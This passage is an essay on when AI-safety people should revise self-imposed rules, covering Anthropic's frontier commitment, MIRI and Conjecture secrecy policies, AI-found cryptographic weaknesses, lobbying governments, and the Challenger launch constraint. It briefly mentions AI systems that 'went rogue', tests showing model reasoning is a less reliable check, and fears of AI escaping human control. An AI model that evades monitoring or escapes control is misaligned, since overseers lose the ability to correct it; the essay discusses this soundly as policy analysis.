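In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version, Opus, beat rival models on most of the common tests. When critics objected, some employees said Anthropic had never explicitly committed to staying behind its rivals. One recalled understanding before joining that Anthropic would think carefully about releases but might advance the state of the art. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and the coding tool Claude Code "very clearly the frontier."

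Nobody can tell whether Anthropic revised a rule, reinterpreted it or broke it, because there is no agreed text. Amodei may have described a strategy that listeners mistook for a promise, or made a promise and changed his mind after ChatGPT intensified the race. He may also have been vague because vagueness reassured people. Habryka believes promises were made but accepts that most of the evidence is private and that outsiders will find it ambiguous.

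But Anthropic had some responsibility even if it never made a promise. Mowshowitz writes that it should have known people were making major life decisions because of this belief, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them. A short public statement in 2023 would have been enough to let investors and job candidates decide whether they still wanted to help.

Bloom complains that the scaling policy replaced the frontier rule as the reason to trust Anthropic, and that Anthropic then didn't keep the policy either. Putting the policy in writing did not prevent this, but it let critics compare the old and new texts, date the change and dispute the reasons for it. With the frontier rule, they had to argue about what Amodei had meant in conversations years earlier.

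Someone who hears a similar assurance today can follow up by email: "I understood you to say that the company will not release a model stronger than the best one already public. Is that a commitment, and will you tell me if it changes?"

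## Does staying quiet about hazardous ideas still reduce risk?

A researcher who turns down every capabilities job may still come across an idea that would make AI more powerful, perhaps while working on safety. How much risk she removes by keeping it to herself depends on what kind of information it is and how soon somebody else would find it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted information hazards into types in *Information Hazards* (2011), without arguing for secrecy in general. Details that someone could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, are a data hazard. An idea hazard can cause harm without such details. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a nuclear chain reaction gave physicists somewhere to start. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous idea that is already public, which saves an adversary from searching through many useless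 ones.

### MIRI's closed research

Under its 2018 policy of keeping results private by default, MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit. It used two examples from mathematics to show why dangerous results were hard to pick out. Interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer, makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something similar would be safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can.

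Some of MIRI's reasons for staying quiet had little to do with hazards. Explaining half-finished ideas takes time, and MIRI believed it had little to spare. It compared its results to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could skip once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced the physics to a few equations.

MIRI did not name the people who would decide on releases, and it set no date for reviewing the policy. It expected to make better decisions about releases later, and thought some delays might be very long. It also conceded that longer delays would leave others less time to build on a result and make them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

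Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Nate Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed." Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Secrecy may have contributed, since outsiders can't find flaws in work they haven't seen, but they also can't check whether it did. If the ideas didn't work, keeping them private also gave little protection, although MIRI could not have known this in 2018.

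At the end of 2020, MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, though it published some theoretical work, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents. It later put policy and communications ahead of research, so the secrecy rule covered less. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a critic complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and was now asking the public for money. An employee replied that MIRI had adopted its closed stance years ago, and that people overstated how much work it had withheld to avoid speeding up AI. It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally ended the policy. The rule may have faded along with the research, which can easily happen when nobody has set a date for reviewing it.

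### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more specific about who decides. Conjecture expected its safety research to turn up ways of making AI more powerful, and wanted to stop them from spreading. It hoped that publishing the policy would make collaboration easier and let outsiders hold it to account and suggest improvements.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to loosen it |
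|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another safety organization | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, since it is already out |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Anyone who intentionally leaked a secret, including senior leaders, would lose their job.

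Conjecture also believed that drawing attention to published ideas could be hazardous. For example, employees could not reveal that the company was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster. But the policy included only a few examples and no general test for whether an idea was hazardous, so much depended on the judgment of Leahy and the project leaders.

The requirement to ask outsiders was the policy's best protection against Conjecture publishing something because it was convenient. But when Conjecture released the policy, it was still recruiting those outsiders, and was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

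Conjecture planned to review its information hazard policy every quarter at a company-wide meeting. The meetings would focus on clarifying the rules and adding new ones that promoted safety, so employees would have had more opportunities to tighten the policy than to loosen it. Conjecture later gave the policy its own web page, *Information Hazard Policy*. Any reviews would have been internal, and outsiders can't tell from the text how often anyone lifted secrecy or leaked something.

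### Why silence is the easier mistake to correct

Publishing a hazardous idea can't be undone, which Conjecture's rule for publication expressed as "no take-back-sies." Because someone who stays quiet can still publish later, waiting is valuable even when publication looks like a good idea.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that publishing an idea would do 60 units of good, and a 20 percent chance that it would do 100 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 28 units on average (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100). If she waits a year, she will learn whether the idea is safe, but the benefit will fall to 50 because safety researchers will have gone a year without it. She would then publish only if the idea was safe, so waiting is worth 40 units on average (0.8 × 50).

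Waiting is better here only because she will have an answer by the end of the year. Otherwise, she would be delaying a benefit for nothing. Silence is also not completely reversible, since safety researchers can't get the lost year back.

### How long a secret lasts

The example also assumes that nobody else publishes the idea during the year. If others would find it at a rate of 0.1 a year, staying quiet delays it by ten years on average, because the average wait is one divided by the rate. At a rate of 2 a year, the average delay is six months.

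AI can change that rate quickly. If AI systems let a field test 20 times as many ideas, the rate at which people would find a given idea rises from 0.1 a year to 2. The July 2026 attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, suggests that such a jump is possible. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. AI will probably speed up the search less when testing an idea requires training a very large model.

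Staying quiet about a hazardous idea hinders safety research, because colleagues can't criticize the idea or build on it. This harm can continue after silence has stopped reducing risk. An AI company that finds the idea may use it without publishing, so that only outsiders, including those who work on safety, still don't know about it.

Suppose a researcher's silence about an idea prevents 10 units of harm a year until a company finds the idea, but reduces the benefit of safety work by 3 units a year for as long as she keeps quiet. She can't see whether a company has found it.

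| Rate of rediscovery | Average time until a company finds it | Harm prevented by five years of silence | Cost of five years of silence | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | Ten years | 39 | 15 | After 12 years |
| 0.5 a year | Two years | 18 | 15 | After two years and five months |
| 2 a year | Six months | 5 | 15 | After seven months |

She should stop keeping quiet when the chance that the idea is still undiscovered falls to 30 percent, because silence then prevents an average of 3 units of harm a year, the same amount that is lost by staying silent. At a discovery rate of 2 a year, silence would be worthwhile for the first seven months, but five years of it would be a clear mistake. Faster research is therefore a reason to keep quiet for less time rather than publish immediately.

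These numbers slightly understate the value of staying quiet, because a discovery by one company counts as if everyone had the idea, while publishing would also give it to slower competitors. But the rate may keep rising as models improve, so the fact that an idea stayed private from 2021 to 2025 is weak evidence that it will stay private for another four years.

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* is more pessimistic about secrets, arguing that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. That may be true in the long run, and Conjecture's figures show how quickly the risk of a leak grows as more people know. But a secret doesn't have to last forever to be useful, as Conjecture's account of chain-of-thought prompting illustrates.

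### Why nobody should lift secrecy alone

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe what happens when any member of a group can act without the others. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The most optimistic member effectively decides for the group, and is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

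Suppose five people hold an idea that should stay private, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If each person reconsiders every year, with a fresh 10 percent chance of error, the chance that the idea gets out within three years rises to 79 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

They should therefore revise the rule together, but they still have to choose how many of them must agree. The next table assumes that each person also has a 10 percent chance of judging a safe idea dangerous.

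| Who can release the idea | Chance of releasing a dangerous idea | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three who agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any four who agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member decides. A simple majority makes the fewest mistakes overall. Four out of five may still be better, since the group can reconsider a safe idea it held back at its next meeting but can't withdraw a dangerous one it shared. Conjecture went further and required everyone on a project to agree before asking outsiders, so it probably kept some harmless ideas private. As with Maria and Tom, shared blind spots would make a real group do worse than the results in the table.

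The five may not all know one another, particularly if some of them found the idea independently. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* covers a related case, in which someone shares an idea that they consider hazardous but the listener doesn't. ("Exfohazardous" information is dangerous because of what other people might do with it, not because of its effect on the person who hears it.) The listener should keep the secret anyway, unless they also know the idea from somewhere else. That exception has a weakness, because hearing the secret may lead the listener to research that produces the same idea, and they may then believe they found it independently.

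### What to share about existing models

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that telling people what existing language models can and can't do reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment in AI. He reasoned that people who understand today's models are less likely to be caught unprepared by later ones, and that abilities developers fail to notice can accumulate until someone starts using them all at once. He was also fairly comfortable with progress on agents built from language models, because they do much of their reasoning in words that people can read.

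Conjecture's policy covered how to train better models, while Christiano was mainly defending reports on what models could already do, so one can agree with both. The hard cases are discoveries that provide both kinds of information. Chain-of-thought prompting showed that models could solve harder problems than people had realized, and also how to get them to do it. On Christiano's view, early publication would have reduced the later surprise and given safety researchers more time to study written reasoning. Conjecture would reply that its policy was meant to slow progress, and that the surprise arrived later because progress was slower.

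Events since 2023 have strengthened one part of Christiano's argument and weakened another. AI companies already invest heavily and test their own models thoroughly, so they probably learn little from an outside report that a model can do something dangerous, while governments and the public can learn more. But OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that readable reasoning is a less reliable protection than it was. A researcher who adopted a broad rule of silence in 2022 could reasonably start publishing measurements of what models can do, while still keeping quiet about cheaper ways to train them.

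### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

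The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In Bostrom's terms, they held back the data but accepted some attention hazard, because attackers now know that there are weaknesses to find. Attackers also know that these weaknesses aren't in the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. Defenders needed the same information because the remedy is to move to those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

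Anthropic had been more open about other findings. It published the attack on HAWK, which nobody had yet deployed. On November 30 it also published results on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser estimated that the proposed quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. Anthropic seems to have withheld only what someone might realistically exploit, which is a better rule than publishing every result or none.

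Cryptographers already had replacement codes, which helped. Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to new ones. Once people have switched, the companies can publish their methods with much less risk. A cheaper way to train dangerous models has no equivalent fix, so someone keeping it private can't expect a date when publishing it becomes safe.

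According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the secret lasted for months. But people had begun to guess. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) mentioned speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. The National Security Agency (NSA) then issued a public warning sooner than the companies expected, which shows that one holder of a secret can force early disclosure on the others even when they consult closely.

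Two companies also made their discoveries separately within a short period. They may not have found the same weaknesses, but the timing suggests that rediscovery is common. If so, withholding the methods probably delays others by months rather than decades. That may be long enough to protect the most important systems if their owners move quickly.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, especially if people need time to assess it and prepare a defense, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded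 a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a financial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

A pause in American research could delay a determined adversary, though she is right that it would not stop one. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If an adversary would need three years to find an attack but could steal it next month, the discovery creates a risk even if its owners are careful about publication. The case for continuing is therefore strongest when a company can protect what it finds and defenders can act on it quickly.

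The NSA appears less convinced than Goldwasser. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused such research at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause and cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research.

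Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions. According to Faisal, these could require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Under such rules, a cleared researcher who thought a secret no longer served its purpose could not settle the matter with colleagues and trusted outsiders, as Conjecture planned to do. She would have to persuade the NSA, which also breaks codes and may prefer that some weaknesses stay secret.

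## Does keeping away from governments still reduce risk?

Unlike a code-breaking researcher who needs the NSA's permission, most people in AI safety in 2022 could avoid dealing with governments, and many of them chose not to lobby officials or call publicly for slower progress.

Scott Alexander explained their reasons on Astral Codex Ten that August. He expected a campaign against AI companies to do the most damage to the ones that could be shamed, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so let companies that cared less about safety take the lead. He asked whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. Since American regulation wouldn't bind China, he added a third option, China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and conceded that a delay of 30 years instead of four might change the answer.

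Alexander also worried about losing allies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most other AI researchers had nothing against safety work. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them as opponents, as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Grace answered such arguments in December 2022. She disagreed that campaigning for caution would betray AI researchers, because the median researcher in surveys already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. She thought people who feared that companies would punish them for speaking up should give that as their reason instead. Others expected any attempt at regulation to fail because voters like research that cures diseases. She replied that US regulators had banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease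 killed 500,000 people a year.

She answered the complaint that regulators don't understand AI by saying that they don't need to understand a field to slow it down. That is probably true, but a clumsy law can slow AI for a while and make a better law harder to pass.

### When racing makes sense

Grace tested the argument about China and Facebook with a game. Two players own ten units each, and building a powerful AI takes one unit. A player who builds alone gets everything the other owns, but building the AI carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both players have. The table shows the average result for one player.

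| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds** | −1 | −6 |
| **Holds back** | 0 | −10 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so an agreement to hold back could last if each side could check that the other was keeping it. This result depends on the chance of destruction, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, so if p is below 45 percent, a player does better to build even if the other holds back. If p is above 90 percent, a player does better to hold back even if the other builds.

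Grace stressed that her numbers were invented. In a more detailed model, she found that going slowly could be best even with a 7 percent chance of doom, because a careful developer's safety work also protected everyone from a reckless rival's system. People who cited the race as a reason to avoid governments were therefore assuming a lot about the danger and how far safety research spreads.

They also assumed that China would refuse to cooperate. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures and concludes that China has signaled a willingness to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. Such statements commit China to very little, but they are a reason to ask before assuming it would refuse.

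### Why MIRI turned to policy

The best-documented reversal is MIRI's 2023 decision, explained in January 2024, to put policy and public communication ahead of research. According to Harlan Stewart of MIRI, the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

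Only the second change concerns governments, and it came about because warnings about extinction were received surprisingly well. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House briefing. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

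That December, Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking the 16 guests, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI to the senators as an institute that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

This is good evidence that officials would listen, but weaker evidence that they would act, since a senator who asks about doomsday may still vote against bills meant to prevent it. MIRI allowed for this, but thought early policy work might still prepare the way for stronger measures after an AI disaster. One person at MIRI dissented in the announcement, and thought that persuading AI companies and scientists would achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has adopted the halt MIRI wants,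 so the dissenter's caution about regulation looks reasonable.

In May 2024 MIRI asked others to follow its example and speak publicly about the danger from AI, because it believed that many people who knew about it had largely kept silent or talked only to insiders. It also rejected advice to be more diplomatic, partly because other groups were already taking that approach, and partly because it thought officials would never adopt the drastic measures it wanted unless they understood the reason for them.

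### Is strategic silence dishonest?

Connor Leahy of Conjecture and his co-author, Gabe, had gone further in 2023. They criticized people who privately wanted all progress toward AGI to stop but publicly backed weaker measures, such as scaling policies, because a stop seemed infeasible. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive. They also thought this hiding hurt people who spoke openly. Because so many kept quiet, others had repeatedly told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a stop.

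A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is the most that might pass, provided she doesn't hide her preference elsewhere. The commenter is right that backing a second-best policy isn't a lie. But Leahy and Gabe identified a real harm, because officials who hear only the second-best proposal will underestimate how worried its supporters are. An advocate can avoid this by asking for $15 while saying she would prefer $20. Leahy's secrecy about research ideas is different, because an official who has never heard of a training method isn't misled about what Conjecture believes.

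It is harder to tell whether candor persuades anyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk much more openly about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares instead concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary industry regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

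Both could explain the veto, as Soares admits. California passed a milder law, SB 53, the next year, which suggests that the drafter was right about what could pass but doesn't show that a law mild enough to pass does enough to reduce the risk.

Soares had better evidence from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they sought comments from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample is small, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public. The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed but pointed out that candor might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025. So someone may have been right to keep quiet in 2022 but wrong to continue.

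### How advocacy can backfire

A 2023 essay, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, warned about laws passed for the wrong reason. Suppose advocates who fear extinction persuade a government to act against jailbreaks because that is easier to argue for. Companies spend heavily, solve the problem and continue building stronger models. The advocates must then tell officials that the technology is still too dangerous for a reason they never mentioned. Officials may feel deceived, and the dispute could easily become political.

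The essay's author has since partly changed their mind, and a commenter gave a reason to doubt the argument. The commenter imagined an 80 percent chance that AI will improve gradually enough for ordinary regulation to help. If modest laws then have a 50 percent chance of preventing disaster, they succeed 40 percent of the time overall, which is much better than a plan that works 5 percent of the time however fast AI improves. If these guesses are roughly right, they make a good case for modest laws, but they don't justify concealing the larger worry, which the commenter didn't want to do either.

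The same essay warned that intelligence agencies would hear claims about AI's power "ten times louder" than claims about its danger. The more general worry is that a moderately informed government is more dangerous than one that knows very little or one that understands the problem well.

A government that has barely thought about superintelligence may still slow AI down for other reasons, such as jobs or children's safety. One that fully understands the danger may negotiate a halt. A government with a partial understanding knows that advanced AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, but it sees China as the threat, not the AI itself, so it races China to build it. Even fully recognizing a danger doesn't guarantee restraint. After World War II, governments knew how destructive nuclear weapons were, but the Baruch Plan for international control of them still failed.

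In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance gave an answer in the middle of this range. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI development if that began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was intent on racing China, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was considering the real problem.

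Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent if officials know little, 50 percent if they are half-informed and 10 percent if they understand the danger. A campaign to inform officials who know little is then worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of getting them to understand the danger, because a failed campaign leaves them half-informed and raises the risk to 50 percent. In 2022 that was a reasonable argument for keeping quiet. But if officials are already half-informed, keeping quiet leaves the risk at 50 percent, and any campaign that improves some officials' understanding reduces it.

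By late 2026 many officials are at least partly informed about AI. The NSA knows that AI can break codes, and the White House has followed the race with China for years. Low government awareness was never clearly safe either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from MIRI, examined several possible futures, including continued light regulation and an American attempt to take unilateral control of AI development. It found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except a coordinated halt.

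### Three years of changing politics

Anyone who revised their rule on avoiding governments after the excitement of 2023 soon had reason to revise it again. Britain called its November 2023 meeting of governments the AI Safety Summit. Two meetings later, in early 2025, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit. At that summit, Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Senator Ted Cruz argued that regulation would put the United States behind China.

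Public attention faded too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) noted that more than 30,000 people had once signed a letter demanding a pause. According to the paper, people had since stopped talking about the end of the world and started using AI for work and to plan their children's birthday parties.

Attention returned in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before but attracted less interest. MIRI also attributes the attention to calls for a slowdown from AI executives and employees, and to a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue.

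On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it is a promise to negotiate, and the only bill in the announcement concerns cybersecurity.

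Some of the 2022 reasons for keeping away from governments have held up better than others. The fear that AI companies would become hostile looks weakest, since many of their employees and some of their leaders have asked the government to help slow AI down. Partisanship is a more serious problem than it was, at least in Washington, where the new Democratic majority seems more willing to regulate AI than the White House does. The race with China is still a strong argument against slowing down alone, but it gives little reason to avoid asking governments to negotiate.

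### Revising at every turn

Suppose a researcher needs a year of meetings and reading before she is useful to officials, and loses her contacts if she stops. Suppose also that the turning points are March 2023, February 2025 and September 2026, and that she notices each one immediately. The table shows her situation until December 2026.

| Policy | Months useful while interest was high, 2023–2025 | Months useful since September 2026 | Months of work while interest was low |
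|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engage only while officials are interested | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Start in March 2023 and continue | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| Start in March 2022 and continue | 23 | 3 | 31 |

Revising her rule each time circumstances change saves her 19 months of work that few officials wanted, but she won't be useful again until September 2027, and interest may have faded by then. She could instead have spent one day a week keeping up her contacts while interest was low, or about four months of full-time work in total. That looks like the best choice unless her work in that period would have been harmful.

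Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, recommended something similar in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025). She expected political interest to keep rising and falling, and suggested preparing laws that couldn't yet pass in case an incident made them politically possible. In the meantime, advocates could promote measures that also served governments' other goals, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, as long as they were honest about their reasons. Burnham made his November statement days after an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he believed AI had assisted.

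MIRI kept its new policy through the downturn. MIRI (2025) reported in December that it had drafted an example international agreement to halt superintelligence, was spending more time with policymakers in Washington, and had just testified to Canada's House of Commons. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) shows that MIRI was still calling for a global halt in June. It therefore had a draft treaty ready when interest returned, though there is little sign yet that any government is using it.

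Britain's AI Security Institute is better evidence for persistence. The government founded it during the enthusiasm of 2023 and dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, but kept it running. In November 2026 it briefed Burnham on the growing risks, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also cited his conversations with the heads of AI companies, but if the government had closed the institute in 2025, he would have had to rely much more on those companies.

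### Informing, advocating and funding

A rule against "engaging with governments" covers activities with very different risks. A researcher can explain evidence to officials or answer their questions, and she can stop whenever she likes. If she advocates a particular law, she may help pass something that lasts for decades, so the worry about bad regulation applies much more strongly. Funding election campaigns is the most likely of these activities to turn AI safety into a partisan issue, because it ties her cause to a candidate or party.

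American law makes similar distinctions. A charity with 501(c)(3) status, the usual tax-exempt form, may inform officials freely, may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A MIRI employee has said that this status limits the organization's work in Washington. MIRI also chooses not to organize protests, which it thinks other groups do better.

The one-year ban that a researcher might adopt in December 2026, on advising or lobbying any government, is therefore too broad. Her worry that officials will misunderstand her is a reason to explain things carefully, and perhaps to start with officials who have technical staff. Her worry that AI researchers will stop trusting her has little force when so many of them are making the same request. She could write this instead:

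> I will answer officials' questions about AI and tell them how dangerous I think it is, even if they ask only about smaller risks. I will support a bill only after reading its full text and asking an opponent what the bill would make harder to fix later. I will not give money to candidates or parties because of their position on AI.

She may answer if the AI Security Institute asks whether a proposed standard would catch a deceptive model, but she must refuse if a party that supports the standard asks her for a donation.

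## How often does revision serve the reviser?

The researcher has rewritten her rule on capabilities work and relaxed her ban on advising governments. She had good reasons both times, but each change also let her do something she may have wanted to do anyway. The five views on revision differ most over how much that coincidence should worry her. If people usually loosen rules that get in their way, she should distrust her reasons, however good they look, and give someone else a say in the decision. If this is rare, she can judge each change on its merits and explain why she made it.

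Records of what people did are more useful for answering this question than their explanations of why they changed a rule. Those explanations won't settle it, because people who have talked themselves into a change sincerely believe their reasons. Some of the best records come from spaceflight, embryo research and medicine, where people wrote rules down before they knew what keeping them would involve.

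### The launch constraint on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how NASA got used to damaged O-rings.

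NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, originally expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. By 1984 engineers had calculated that this erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers treated the difference as a safety margin and kept flying. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a joint from an April flight and found erosion of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The main O-ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the backup.

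Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under the written definition, a constraint blocks launches until engineers have fixed the problem or have sufficient reason to believe it won't occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next seven flights, including Challenger's last. Hot gas reached an O-ring again on five of the first six.

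Mulloy had a technical reason. He believed that the O-ring had failed because a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch could miss a bad seal, and that a test at 200 would catch one. But he also knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with O-ring trouble in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent.

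Mulloy granted exceptions to the constraint and also reinterpreted it in a way that made it less demanding. He testified that managers had to "address" the problem in the review before each flight. When the commission's chairman asked whether that meant thinking about it, Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within their experience. Under that interpretation, each flight that returned safely with a damaged O-ring made it easier to accept damage on the next one.

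NASA had already waived a more basic rule, which required critical systems to have a working backup. In 1982 managers accepted that the second O-ring in the joint might not seal if the first one failed. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA waived the requirement for the joint. Two managers said in interviews that NASA did so to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied it.

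The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the Challenger disaster. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations and examined them in depth. She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers. She called what went wrong "the normalization of deviance," which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains as the process by which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organization. Engineers kept making repairs, and because the shuttle kept coming back, the repairs seemed to work. Vaughan told Retro Report that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

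If Vaughan is right, a group can loosen a safety rule to suit its schedule without anyone acting in bad faith. For a careful AI company, that is more worrying than a story about reckless managers. The case is also a reason to require outside consent for such changes. Mulloy both imposed the constraint and waived it, and his superiors apparently didn't know it existed, although NASA's procedures required Marshall, the center where he worked, to report it to them.

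But people study Challenger because it ended in disaster. Waivers that did no harm are rarely studied, so the case shows how self-serving exceptions can accumulate but provides almost no evidence of how often they do.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Scientists have long followed a rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* traces it to a 1979 report by an American ethics board and a 1984 report by Britain's Warnock Committee. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the beginning of the body's layout, appears around day 14.

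For decades the 14-day rule did not restrict embryo researchers in practice, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016, researchers kept embryos growing for about 13 days. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, at least one article proposing to move the limit has appeared every year since. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, linked the calls for change to such advances. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research withdrew its endorsement of the rule.

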